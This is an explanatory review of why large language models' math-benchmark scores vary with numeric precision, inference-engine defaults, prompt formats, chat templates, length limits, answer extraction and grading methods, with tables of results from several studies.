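Running the model in FP32 is the simplest remedy. When Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty compared formats, batching changed the top token at 320 of 32,640 positions in BF16, 45 in FP16 and none in FP32. But Yuan and colleagues estimate that FP32 doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16.

LayerCast is a proposed compromise that stores the model's weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each calculation. On six A100 setups, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored either 86.6% or 86.8% on MATH-500 with this method. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32.

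Du and colleagues looked for a fix that needs less computation. They first ran TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on 100 GSM8K questions in both BF16 and FP16. The two formats gave identical text on 41 questions. On 30 of the other 59, the outputs first differed at a token where the top two scores were exactly equal in BF16, which is coarse enough that it can round two slightly different scores to the same number. Their fix recalculates the final layer, which produces the token scores, in FP32 whenever the top two scores are less than 0.001 apart.

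This recalculation was needed for about 1% of tokens and added less than 4% to the running time. It raised the number of identical outputs from 41 to 63. Recalculating for every token took about two and a half times as long and produced slightly fewer identical outputs (60), because it also changed some choices that were already the same in both formats.

The method can't repair differences that build up in earlier layers, and its benefit varies a lot between models. The share of identical outputs rose by 36 percentage points for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct but by only 3 for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The method gave no benefit with batches of 8 or more, which rules it out for most large benchmark runs, where processing one question at a time would be slow.

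Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty tried to remove near-ties by adding a training penalty whenever the model's two best tokens were too close. On GSM8K, this reduced token changes by 35%, but it also lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points, which is more than rounding usually changes a score.

### Engine defaults and numerical drift

Rounding contributes little to the largest differences between engines. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) compared vLLM, SGLang, llama.cpp, LMDeploy and Ollama, using Hugging Face's transformers library as the reference. They ran five models on GSM8K and three other benchmarks, always with greedy decoding, FP16, the same type of GPU and a batch size of one.

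They also applied the chat templates themselves so that the engines would not format the prompts differently. Standard models could write up to 2,048 tokens and reasoning models up to 32,768. Each score is an average over 12 random seeds, although the seed should not affect greedy decoding.

The GSM8K scores, in percent, were as follows:

| Model | transformers | vLLM | SGLang | LMDeploy | Ollama | Spread |
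|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 90.83 | 90.47 | 90.45 | 90.45 | 90.75 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 91.74 | 91.72 | 91.74 | 91.79 | 91.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 94.39 | 94.16 | 94.31 | 94.01 | 94.01 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.23 | 83.85 | 84.23 | 84.53 | 74.30 | 10.24 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 78.47 | 78.32 | 78.24 | 73.54 | 61.87 | 16.60 |

The spread is the difference between the highest and lowest scores. It includes llama.cpp's scores, which stayed within 0.4 points of the reference for every model.

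The choice of engine hardly matters for the three Qwen3 models, but it can reverse a comparison between the other two. Llama 3.1 8B beats R1-Distill-Qwen-7B by almost 6 points on the reference software and by more than 12 on Ollama. If one paper tested Llama on Ollama and another tested the R1 distillation on transformers, a table that copied both scores would put the R1 distillation ahead by 78.47% to 74.30%. Readers could not spot the cause unless both papers named their engines, and many papers don't.

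Pape and colleagues traced most of the large gaps to two defaults. One is adding an extra start token. Some models use a special token at the beginning of the text, which the chat template should supply. Ollama added another to prompts the researchers had already formatted, even in a mode that should leave the prompt unchanged. LMDeploy did the same with R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Qwen3 4B was unaffected because its template doesn't use a start token.

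The other default is Ollama's repetition penalty of 1.1, which makes tokens that have already appeared less likely. A mathematical solution has to repeat numbers and symbols, so the penalty can push the model away from the correct next token. Decoding is also no longer greedy in the usual sense, because Ollama picks the token with the highest score after the penalty, which may not be the model's first choice. Setting the penalty to 1.0 turns it off.

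The researchers changed one setting at a time and ran GSM8K again. These are some of the resulting changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change | Engine | Llama 3.1 8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the extra start token | Ollama | +8.34 | +7.35 | not applicable |
| Remove the extra start token | LMDeploy | not applicable | +4.70 | not applicable |
| Turn off the repetition penalty | Ollama | +1.67 | +11.67 | 0.00 |
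| Turn off prefix caching | Ollama | −1.06 | −0.47 | −0.23 |
| Turn off prefix caching | vLLM | +0.46 | 0.00 | +0.20 |

Removing the start token brought LMDeploy's score for the R1 distillation to 78.24%, the same as SGLang's. On Ollama, the effects of the two corrections for this model, tested separately, add up to 19.0 points, more than the 16.6-point gap, so they must overlap. These tests don't show whether making both changes would close the gap completely.

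The last two rows of the table show numerical drift. With prefix caching, an engine saves its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuses them when another prompt starts the same way. This should not affect the answer, but it can, because processing a prompt in pieces changes the order of the sums. The effects are small and go in both directions, so no setting is reliably better for accuracy. Turning off CUDA graphs, which replay a recorded sequence of GPU operations to save time, changed GSM8K scores by at most 0.15 points. Evaluators can correct an extra start token or a penalty once they notice it, but drift is harder to remove because it comes from the optimizations that make these engines fast.

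Pape and colleagues also found a case where the older explanation, concurrent execution, applies. When two tokens have exactly the same score, PyTorch, which the transformers library runs on, always picks the one with the lower ID. LMDeploy picked whichever token a parallel search happened to return. Making LMDeploy follow PyTorch's rule lowered Llama's GSM8K score by 0.45 points and changed the other two models' scores by less than 0.1 points.

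Most combinations of model and engine gave the same GSM8K score with all 12 seeds. A few did not, including Qwen3 4B on vLLM, which had a standard deviation of 0.15 points. These runs all used a batch size of one, so changes in batch size can't be the only reason repeated runs differ.

Hardware affected scores much less than the engine did. Repeating the GSM8K runs for Llama and the R1 distillation on an L40 GPU instead changed no engine's score by more than one point. The spread between engines remained, at 11.5 points for Llama and 17.2 for the R1 distillation. On the four systems that could process batches, raising the batch size from one to four changed scores by about half a point at most. Sampling at temperature 0.7 didn't close the gap either, and Ollama still scored 61.70% with the R1 distillation.

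### When different text gets a different grade

Most differences in the text don't change the grade. Yuan and colleagues found that for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16, outputs differed across the 12 setups on 99.6% of MATH-500 questions, but the standard deviation of the score was only about one point. In FP32, outputs differed on 5.8% of questions.

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on 256 GSM8K questions within one engine, vLLM, using greedy decoding and a limit of 512 tokens, and changed only the attention software, from FlashAttention to FlashInfer. Both compute how much each token should draw on earlier ones, but they use different kernels. The switch altered 55.1% of the outputs. Reruns with the same attention software altered only 0.86% on average, so ordinary variation between runs can't explain the effect. In similar tests with a shorter length limit, the switch altered 39.1% of outputs from Llama-3.1-8B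 and 43.0% from Mistral-7B.

Qwen3-8B scored 90.2% with FlashAttention and 92.6% with FlashInfer, a difference of six questions. Verma didn't repeat this comparison on other questions, so the gap is weak evidence that FlashInfer gives better answers. A paper could easily present the same gap between two training methods as progress.

Verma measured how prefix caching affects correctness on five separate sets of 200 GSM8K questions. Turning caching on changed 46.9% of Qwen3-8B's outputs. On average, 1.5% of its answers went from right to wrong and 1.4% from wrong to right, so its score barely changed. For Llama-3.1-8B, 2.0% went from right to wrong and 2.9% from wrong to right, but the net gain of 0.9 points was smaller than the variation between the five sets.

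An engine's default settings can change many more answers than the difference in scores suggests. In tests by Pape and colleagues, Ollama and the reference software gave different final answers from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 361 of the 1,319 GSM8K questions. The 16.6-point gap between their scores accounts for only 219 of these. The other 142 either cancelled out in the scores or were cases where both answers were wrong.

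Nearly equal scores can come from different sets of correct answers. Du and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 100 GSM8K questions, without a chat template and with a limit of 256 tokens. It scored 27% in BF16 and 28% in FP16. Two evaluators would probably conclude that they had reproduced each other's work, yet the model answered only 18 questions correctly in both formats. It answered nine correctly only in BF16 and ten only in FP16. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which had its usual chat template and scored 66%, the format changed the grade on just 2% of questions. The two tests differ in both model and prompt, so it's unclear from them whether the model or the prompt made Llama's answers more stable.

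## Chain-of-thought prompts, worked examples and chat templates

The choice of prompt can have almost no effect on a score or account for most of it. Adding eight worked examples changes the average GSM8K score of recent instruction-tuned models by less than a point. But two groups that prompted the same small base model differently reported 3.3% and 35.0% on MATH questions. Papers usually describe the prompt with a short label such as "zero-shot" or "8-shot CoT", and each label covers many different prompts.

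### How step-by-step prompts began

Early few-shot prompts, like the one in the original MATH paper, paired each example question with only its answer. In 2022, Wei and colleagues at Google wrote eight simple word problems and put a few sentences of reasoning, which they called a chain of thought, before each answer. With these examples in its prompt, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, solved 56.9% of the GSM8K test questions, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only the answers. The gain appeared mainly in models with around 100 billion parameters or more, and smaller models tended to write fluent but illogical solutions.

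Kojima and colleagues showed in the same year that a model could reason without examples. They put "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the GSM8K score of an OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, rose from 10.4% to 40.7%. Because the reasoning didn't end in a fixed form, they had to send it back to the model with a second prompt to get the answer as a numeral. Prompting with eight worked examples that included reasoning gave a higher score, 48.7%.

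The usual few-shot prompt for MATH comes from Minerva, a version of PaLM that Google trained further on mathematical and scientific text. The prompt has four worked examples, each ending with a fixed sentence that gives the final answer, followed by "I hope it is correct." The largest Minerva model scored 33.6% on MATH, compared with 8.8% for PaLM, because of the extra training rather than the prompt. In a zero-shot prompt used in 2025, Hochlehnert and colleagues still instructed the model to end with "I hope it is correct".

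### One question in three formats

Here is the robe question from GSM8K in an answer-only format, with an example from Wei and colleagues. Both questions are shortened.

```
Q: There are 15 trees in the grove. ... How many trees did
the grove workers plant today?
A: The answer is 6.

Q: A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber ... How many bolts in
total does it take?
A:
```

In a few-shot chain-of-thought prompt, the example includes its reasoning:

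```
Q: There are 15 trees in the grove. ...
A: There are 15 trees originally. ... 21 - 15 = 6.
The answer is 6.

(seven more examples)

Q: A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber ... How many bolts in
total does it take?
A:
```

A zero-shot prompt replaces the examples with an instruction:

```
A robe takes 2 bolts of blue fiber ... How many bolts in
total does it take?
Please reason step by step, and put your final answer
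within \boxed{}.
```

The eight worked examples in the second prompt elicit reasoning, because a model is likely to follow eight solutions that have written steps with another of the same kind. They also show the answer format. All eight end with "The answer is" and a number, so the model's solution probably will too, and the program that extracts the answer can search for that phrase.

A single sentence in the zero-shot prompt can be enough to get an instruction-tuned model to reason step by step and box its final answer. A base model may treat that sentence as part of a document rather than a request. It might solve the problem without boxing the answer, or go on to invent another problem. Cheng and colleagues used only instruction-tuned models in their study because the base models they tried in preliminary tests often gave repetitive responses or ignored the instruction. For a base model,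 worked examples are the most dependable way to show where the answer should go.

### Two scores for one base model

Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3% on MATH-500 for the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B, averaged over three random seeds. Qwen's technical report lists 35.0% on MATH for the same model, with four worked examples in the prompt. The use of a subset of MATH can't explain much of the gap, because choosing 500 questions at random would typically move a 35% score by about two points.

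The prompt is the most likely cause of the gap. Hochlehnert and colleagues printed three prompt templates, none with a worked example, and said they matched the template to the model, but they didn't state which one they used for this score. They also sampled their answers, and Fan found that the decoding method alone can change a base model's score considerably. It is therefore unknown how much of the gap comes from the missing examples.

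The pattern reverses for the larger base model in the same family, Qwen2.5-7B. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 64.6%, while Qwen reports 49.8% with four examples. The Hochlehnert protocol therefore doesn't lower every base model's score, and adding a fixed amount won't convert one group's scores into the other's.

The choice of baseline has a large effect on how much later training seems to achieve. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 3.3% for the Qwen2.5-1.5B base model and 57.5% for the instruction-tuned version, a gain of 54 points. Against the base score that Qwen reported, the gain is only about 22 points. SimpleRL-Zoo, a version that other researchers trained from the base model with reinforcement learning, scored 12.0%. This is more than three times the 3.3% baseline but well below Qwen's, so someone who used Qwen's figure would conclude that the training had made the model much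 worse. Part of any gain over the 3.3% may come from learning to give an answer in a readable form.

### Examples add little for recent instruction-tuned models

Cheng and colleagues tested the value of examples on the full GSM8K and MATH test sets. Their models included Qwen2.5 from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and Llama 3 from 1 to 70 billion. Every prompt, with or without examples, contained the boxed-answer instruction shown above, and every model used greedy decoding.

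Worked examples brought almost no benefit when the researchers scored every prompt by reading the boxed answer. In their earlier tests on GSM8K, the eight examples from Wei and colleagues seemed to help, but the evaluation software took the last number in each response as the answer and so marked some correct zero-shot answers wrong. When the researchers changed the software to read the boxed answer, the zero-shot prompt scored higher, but that comparison was uneven because they had corrected only the zero-shot scores.

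To find out what the examples had contributed under the original rule, the researchers blanked out parts of them. Accuracy fell when they replaced the example questions with "xxx", and fell further when they replaced the reasoning as well. It stayed above the zero-shot level when only the phrase "So the answer is" remained, and dropped to that level when they removed the phrase too. This is strong evidence that the examples had mainly shown the model how to end its response.

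To check whether the eight examples were a poor choice, Cheng and colleagues tried seven ways of selecting examples from the training questions, including at random, by similarity to the test question and by the complexity of the reasoning. In most cases the scores were no higher than the zero-shot score. A few selections beat it on GSM8K by around 0.2 points, which is two or three questions.

They also replaced the example solutions with ones from two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max. These worked better than ordinary examples but rarely better than no examples. One exception was Qwen2.5-72B, which did slightly better on MATH with six solutions from Qwen2.5-Max than with none. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most tests.

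Older and weaker models (Llama-2-7B, Qwen-7B and Llama-3.2-1B) did improve considerably with examples under the corrected rule, so the examples must have helped them with reasoning as well as format. A table that uses an eight-example prompt throughout will therefore show a smaller gap between these models and recent ones than a zero-shot table would.

Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore the examples. They cite maps of attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens, that show little attention to the example section. However, their error counts for Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K suggest that the examples do affect its answers. The model got 91 questions wrong with both prompts, 92 only without examples and 91 only with them. The two scores differ by one question, but the grade changed on 183. The model may still not have learned anything from the examples,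 since even a change of number format can alter many answers.

A second group published average scores. Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-SEM*, compared prompts with and without eight worked examples on 100 GSM8K questions and two sets of variations on them. GSM-Symbolic, one of these sets, changes the names and numbers in the questions. The scores are averages over nine models:

| Questions | Eight examples | No examples |
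|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.57% | 89.86% |
| Paraphrased GSM8K | 87.06% | 87.57% |
| GSM-Symbolic | 87.09% | 86.23% |

The differences are all less than a point, and they don't all favour the same prompt. But scores for individual models may have changed by more than the nine-model average, and 100 questions is a small test. The grading also reduced any benefit from showing a format, because Singh and colleagues used a language model as judge alongside a program that extracts numbers, and the judge could recognise a correct answer wherever it appeared.

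In 2022, eight worked examples raised text-davinci-002's score 8 points above its zero-shot step-by-step score. Cheng and colleagues suggest that newer models no longer need examples because they were trained on so many written solutions, but they didn't test this explanation directly.

*MGSM-Pro* (Xu, Uemura and colleagues, 2026) used the same zero-shot prompt to test open and closed models on translated GSM8K questions in nine languages. The prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning in English and a final number without units. It didn't ask for a boxed answer, so "zero-shot CoT" covers more than one answer format.

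### Chat templates and where the examples go

The special tokens in a chat template mark where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Without them, an instruction-tuned model may continue the question as ordinary text instead of answering it. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared three prompts: the question with a mathematical instruction in the model's chat template, the question alone in the template, and the question with no template. Accuracy was highest with both the instruction and the template, and it dropped without the template, particularly for instruction-tuned models. The researchers add that some base models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, may do better with the bare question.

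A missing chat template and the short length limit may partly explain why Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct did so badly on GSM8K in the tests by Du and colleagues. A template can also be wrong, as when Ollama added a second start token.

A published template doesn't always show exactly what the model received. In the math prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues print, the question appears inside the section reserved for the model's reasoning. This is probably a mistake in the printed table rather than in the experiment, in which case anyone who copied the prompt exactly would run a different test.

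With a chat template, the evaluator can put all the worked examples and the test question into one user message. The evaluator can also write each example as an earlier exchange, with the question as a user message and the solution as the model's reply. Both are few-shot prompts with the same examples, but the special tokens fall in different places.

In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested models on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions, always using each model's own chat template. Llama-3.2-3B answered 88.5% correctly without examples and 67.7% with two solved examples in the same message as the question. The loss ranged from 10 to 51 points depending on how the instructions were worded.

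When Li and Ni gave the same two examples as earlier turns of the conversation, accuracy was 89%, compared with 67% in the same test when they used a single message. Falcon3-3B, another small model, barely changed in accuracy. The single-message format also reversed some rankings. Llama-3.2-3B was 3.8 points ahead of Qwen2-1.5B without examples but 16.6 points behind it with two.

The loss on GSM8K could be much smaller or larger, because the models Li and Ni tested never wrote a solution. Li and Ni took the highest-scoring answer letter as the model's answer. Anyone who runs a few-shot GSM8K prompt on an instruction-tuned model still has to make the same choice, and a label such as "5-shot" doesn't record it.

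### Large prompt effects in diffusion language models

Published GSM8K scores for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion language model, differ by up to 9 points between studies that used the same decoding method and generation settings. To find out why, *Understanding Evaluation Inconsistency in Diffusion Large Language Models* (Zhang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) varied only the prompt. The experiments used one GPU, a batch size of one and decoding without random sampling, so repeated runs gave identical results. Responses were limited to 128 tokens.

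The table shows GSM8K scores, in percent, for three diffusion models. In these runs the model filled in one token at a time.

| Prompt | LLaDA-8B-Instruct | LLaDA-1.5 | Dream-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Q:" and "A:" | 77.33 | 78.54 | 76.27 |
| "Q:" and "A: Let's think step by step." | 74.60 | 77.86 | 78.01 |
| "Question:" and "Answer:" | 71.72 | 73.92 | 76.19 |
| "Question:" and "Answer:", three examples | 76.35 | 78.01 | 72.71 |
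| "Question:" and "Answer:", five examples | 74.98 | 77.79 | 73.39 |
| Detailed instructions for the final line | 76.88 | 78.32 | 65.28 |

Writing "Question" and "Answer" in full instead of "Q" and "A" lowers LLaDA-8B-Instruct's score by 5.6 points. Adding three worked examples to the full-word prompt raises the score by 4.6 points, which still leaves it 1.0 point below the "Q" and "A" prompt without examples. An evaluator who tested only the full-word prompt would conclude that examples help this model.

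The prompt can also change which model scores higher. LLaDA-8B-Instruct leads Dream-7B by 11.6 points with detailed instructions for the final line, but trails it by 3.4 points with "Let's think step by step". On MATH-500, adding four worked examples lowered LLaDA-8B-Instruct's score from 37.6% to 34.0% and raised Dream-7B's from 39.0% to 42.6%.

More examples don't always raise the score. With the "Question:" prompt, LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored 71.72% with no examples, 76.04% with one, 76.72% with two, 76.35% with three and 75.44% with four. Almost all of the gain comes from the first example, which would make sense if the examples mainly show the format, but Zhang and colleagues didn't run a masking test that could confirm this.

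LLaDA-8B-Instruct scored from 68.16% to 78.47% across eight prompts that differed in wording and style but had the same meaning and asked for the same output format. This range of more than ten points is slightly wider than the 9-point gap between published scores.

A third experiment used prompts that differed only in single words or characters, such as a stray apostrophe at the start. The highest and lowest scores were 1.07 points apart for LLaDA-8B-Instruct, a diffusion model, when it filled in one token at a time, and 0.91 points apart for Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model. The diffusion model was therefore hardly more sensitive to these changes at this setting. Its gap grew to 3.79 points when it filled in four tokens at each step. The model has to choose each of these tokens without seeing the other three, so they may not fit together, and a small change in the prompt can also change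 which positions it fills first.

Zhang and colleagues didn't test Qwen3-8B on the eight reworded prompts, so it's unclear whether the ten-point range is typical of diffusion models or whether an ordinary model of similar strength would show a similar range. Qwen3-8B also scored close to 92%, which leaves less room for a prompt to improve its score.

The effect of the available response length also depends on the prompt. Without an instruction to reason, accuracy fell as the available length rose above 128 tokens, because the model tended to skip the working and write only the answer. With an instruction to reason, accuracy rose with length and levelled off beyond 512 tokens.

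A paper that tests a new method with only one prompt could report an improvement where another prompt would show a loss. On GSM8K with LLaDA-8B-Instruct, Elastic-Cache, a technique for making diffusion models faster, scored 1.9 points above standard decoding with the five-example prompt and 0.8 points below it with "Let's think step by step".

Zhang and colleagues recommend averaging over several prompts. When they left out one of their eight prompts at a time, the ranking of methods hardly changed. Its correlation with the full ranking was 0.94, where 1 means identical order. Rankings from two single prompts had an average correlation of 0.54. The 0.94 is inflated because the two averages share seven prompts, but averaging should still give a steadier ranking than any one prompt.

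### What "5-shot" and "8-shot CoT" leave open

"8-shot" specifies only the number of examples in the prompt. An evaluator also has to choose the examples, their order, the labels around them, any instruction, and the stop sequences, which are strings that make the software end the response as soon as the model writes one. A single harness can offer several versions of the same benchmark, each with its own defaults.

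The Language Model Evaluation Harness, an open-source program from the research group EleutherAI, has separate GSM8K tasks for different prompts. Three of them are shown here, together with the eight-example prompt from Cheng and colleagues, who ran their tests in another harness, OpenCompass:

| Prompt | Examples | Text around the question | How example solutions end | Stop sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
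| `gsm8k` | Five from the training set | "Question:", "Answer:" | `#### 6` | "Question:" |
| `gsm8k_cot` | Eight from Wei and colleagues | "Q:", "A:" | "The answer is 6." | "Q:" |
| `gsm8k_cot_zeroshot` | None | "Q:", "A: Let's think step by step." | No examples | "Q:" |
| Cheng and colleagues | Eight from Wei and colleagues | "Question:", boxed-answer instruction, "Answer:" | `\boxed{6}` | Not stated |

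The second and fourth prompts are both "8-shot CoT" and use the same eight problems, but each shows the model a different way to end its answer. The fourth also repeats the instruction after every example question. The harness has another version for Llama models that follows Meta's evaluation settings and uses its own instruction and closing sentence.

The examples in the `gsm8k` task contain reasoning, although the task doesn't have "CoT" in its name. They are GSM8K training solutions, including the calculator marks in double angle brackets. A paper that reports "GSM8K (5-shot)" may therefore have used a chain-of-thought prompt without calling it one. The five examples are drawn at random, so the prompt depends on the seed as well as the task definition.

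Stop sequences matter most for base models, which often follow a finished solution with a new question. In the `gsm8k` task, the response ends when the model writes "Question:". In `gsm8k_cot` it ends at "Q:", so a model that labels its next question "Question:" keeps generating, and a rule that extracts the last number may then take it from the invented problem. A stop sequence can also end a response too soon. If an instruction-tuned model begins by restating the problem after the word "Question:", the `gsm8k` task will cut off the response before the model solves the problem.

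For instruction-tuned models, the person running the harness also chooses whether to apply the chat template and whether to present the examples as earlier turns. One task name can therefore produce at least three prompts: plain text, a single user message, or a conversation. To reproduce a score, a reader needs either the complete text that the model received or the harness and its version, the task name and both settings.

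Hochlehnert and colleagues measured how much scores can change between evaluation harnesses when the model, hardware, decoding settings and seeds stay the same. They ran two reasoning models on AIME 2024 in lighteval and evalchemy, which can differ in their prompts and in how they extract answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B scored 26.6% in both. S1.1-7B, a Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, scored 22.2% in lighteval and 17.7% in evalchemy. With 30 questions and three seeds, those scores correspond to 20 and 16 correct answers out of 90, so the difference could be due to chance.

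## Length limits, answer extraction and grading

The length limit, the extraction rule and the grader also affect a model's score. Each can change it by more than the usual gap between competing models. The same Qwen3-8B responses to MATH-500 scored 18.55%, 78.15% or 96.35%, depending only on how the evaluator extracted and graded the answers.

### Responses that run out of room

An engine cuts off a response at the length limit, even in mid-sentence, and a question without a final answer normally counts as wrong, however good the reasoning was. Verma measured the effect of this truncation by running Qwen3-8B on the full GSM8K test set with different limits. The model decoded greedily, with its long reasoning mode off, and only the limit changed:

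| Limit in tokens | Accuracy | Truncated responses |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

The score in the first row corresponds to one correct answer out of 1,319. At 256 tokens, only 40.8% of the responses were complete, yet the model scored 51.55%. Truncated responses must therefore have earned credit on at least a tenth of the questions, either because the model had already stated its answer or because a number in its working happened to match the correct answer.

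Raising the limit further made almost no difference. When Verma increased it from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens, seven final answers changed, one from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. The average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, because the model nearly always stopped on its own. A generous limit therefore adds few tokens for a model that finishes its answers.

Reasoning models need a much higher token limit because they may try several methods and check their work before they begin the solution. With reasoning mode on and a 256-token limit, Qwen3-8B used all of its tokens on its chain of thought and never began the solution. It still scored 8.4%, so the extraction rule must have picked some correct numbers out of the unfinished reasoning.

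On MATH-500, a typical response from the same model in reasoning mode has about 4,900 tokens, according to *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post by researchers who train such models. That is about 17 times the GSM8K average without reasoning, although the harder questions must account for some of the difference. Some responses run much longer, so the limit has to be well above the typical length, and the researchers set it at 30,000 tokens. The 2,048-token limit that Pape and colleagues set for standard models would probably cut off most of these responses.

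A low token limit favours models that write briefly, so giving every model the same limit doesn't make a comparison fair. For example, the training method CRISP shortened Qwen3-8B's typical MATH-500 response to about 2,050 tokens. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the original model would be cut off on many problems that the trained model would have room to finish. The training would then seem to have made the model better at mathematics, when it had mainly made it more concise.

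A high truncation rate doesn't always mean that the limit is too low. Fan found truncated greedy responses in a small reasoning model. If they were stuck in repetition loops, most would probably fail at any limit, and the decoding method should be changed instead. For ordinary truncation, Verma recommends raising the limit on a separate set of questions until almost every response finishes and the score levels off. Papers should then report the limit, the response lengths and the share of truncated responses, so that readers can check that share first when a score is surprisingly low.

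### Finding the answer in the text

To isolate the effect of extraction, Verma generated one set of Qwen3-8B responses to GSM8K and applied three rules to exactly the same text:

| Rule | Correct answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after `####` | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| Number after "answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign | 720 | 54.59% |

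The strict `####` rule follows the format of GSM8K's reference solutions and extracts nothing if the model leaves out the marker. The last-number rule needs no marker, but it can pick the wrong number if the model keeps writing after giving its answer. The third rule searches for common phrases and patterns, and uses the last number only if none match. It did badly because the patterns also matched intermediate steps in a calculation.

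Verma didn't test the boxed-answer rule, which is common in papers on MATH and on reasoning models. All four rules can fail to extract the right answer from a correct solution, as in these invented responses to the robe question, where the correct answer is 3.

| Rule | Response | What the rule finds |
|---|---|---|
| Number after `####` | `2 + 1 = 3. The answer is 3.` | Nothing |
| Last number | `#### 3 (2 blue and 1 white)` | 1 |
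| Phrase or equals sign | `The answer is 2 + 1 = 3.` | 2 |
| Boxed answer | `Blue \boxed{2}, white \boxed{1}, total 3.` | 2 or 1 |

At least one of the other rules would extract the answer correctly from each response, so switching rules recovers some answers and loses others. The last-number rule performed best in this test, but Cheng and colleagues found that it led to correct answers being marked wrong when their prompt asked for a boxed answer. The best rule depends on the answer format specified in the prompt and how reliably the model follows it.

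These responses had a 512-token limit, as did one run in the truncation test. That run scored 92.04%, higher than the score under any of the three rules here. The two experiments probably used different prompts or extraction rules, so their scores are not directly comparable, even though the author, model and length limit were the same.

Extraction rules can also extract the wrong number. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, studied MGSM, which consists of 250 GSM8K questions translated into ten languages. A widely used MGSM scoring script deletes commas and treats a full stop as a decimal point, so it converts 2.000, which can mean two thousand in French, to 2. Correcting this raised GPT-5's French score by about 10 points, and correcting faulty translations and unclear questions added another 8.4.

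These errors affected the comparison between open and closed models. Before the corrections, GPT-5 scored 80.0% in French and Gemma 3 12B, a much smaller open model from Google, scored 79.2%. A reader might have concluded that GPT-5 had no real advantage in French mathematics. After both corrections, GPT-5 scored 98.4% and Gemma 3 12B scored 93.2%.

An output format required by the prompt can cause similar trouble. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, told instruction-tuned models to put their reasoning and answer in separate JSON fields. Base models could write freely, and a small language model extracted their answers. All scores are pass@20.

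On GSM8K without worked examples, the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3 70B solved 58.15% of the questions and its base version solved 90.82%. Munjal and colleagues conclude that base models are often better in this setting, but the low instruction-tuned scores look more like a formatting or extraction failure. Four instruction-tuned models, from 8 billion to about a trillion parameters, all scored between 67% and 70% without worked examples and above 95% with eight in the prompt. One of them, Qwen3-8B, solved 67.93% with 20 attempts in their test without examples but 93.18% with a single greedy answer in Verma's test.

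### Three ways to compare answers

Many MATH answers have several correct forms, and evaluators use three kinds of grader to compare them: string matching, symbolic algebra and language models.

A string-matching grader first puts both answers into a standard form, for example by removing spaces and replacing `\dfrac`, which prints a larger fraction, with `\frac`. It then checks whether the characters are identical. This is fast and predictable, but it handles only the variations that the grader's programmer anticipated. In an example from *TinyV* (2025), a paper on wrongly rejected answers, the reference ends an interval with `+\infty` and the model's answer ends it with `\infty`. A rule-based grader rejects the answer because of the missing plus sign, even though the two intervals mean the same thing.

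Symbolic graders convert the LaTeX into mathematical expressions and use algebra software, usually the SymPy library, to test whether they are equal. For (x − 1)² and x² − 2x + 1, the software can expand the first expression, subtract the second and get zero. The conversion can introduce errors. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) reports that the grader released with Qwen2.5 dropped the exponent from a boxed a². An error like this could lead the grader to reject a correct answer or accept a wrong one.

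The third kind of grader is a language model that reads the reference and the answer, and sometimes the question, and decides whether they agree. It can use context that a set of rules lacks. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that rule-based graders rejected 45° for a question about an angle because the reference was π/4. A small reasoning model used as a grader converted the units and accepted the answer.

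A more flexible grader isn't always more accurate. If a question asks for the factors of x² − 2x + 1, a purely symbolic grader would accept the unfactored expression because it equals (x − 1)². String matching would correctly reject it. Allowing for rounding can also cause errors. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested a symbolic grader that ignored differences of up to one part in 10,000. It rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 but accepted every one when the reference was 10,000 or more, so a model could answer 10,001 instead of 10,000 on a word problem and get full credit.

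### One set of Qwen3 responses, three scores

*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* collected eight responses to each MATH-500 question from both Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, or 4,000 per model. It calls both models "base" because they had not yet undergone the paper's own training, but they are the released reasoning models. The models were prompted to end with a line in the form "Answer:" followed by the answer. Qwen3 had learned during its original training to put final answers in a box, and it often did so without adding the "Answer:" line.

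The researchers then scored the same responses in three ways. The first scorer looked for "Answer:" in the last 300 characters and compared strings. The second also read the box when it found no such line. The third was Math-Verify, a symbolic grader from Hugging Face that does its own extraction. These are the average scores:

| Model and questions | "Answer:" line, strings | Line or box, strings | Math-Verify |
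|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, MATH-500 | 18.55% | 78.15% | 96.35% |
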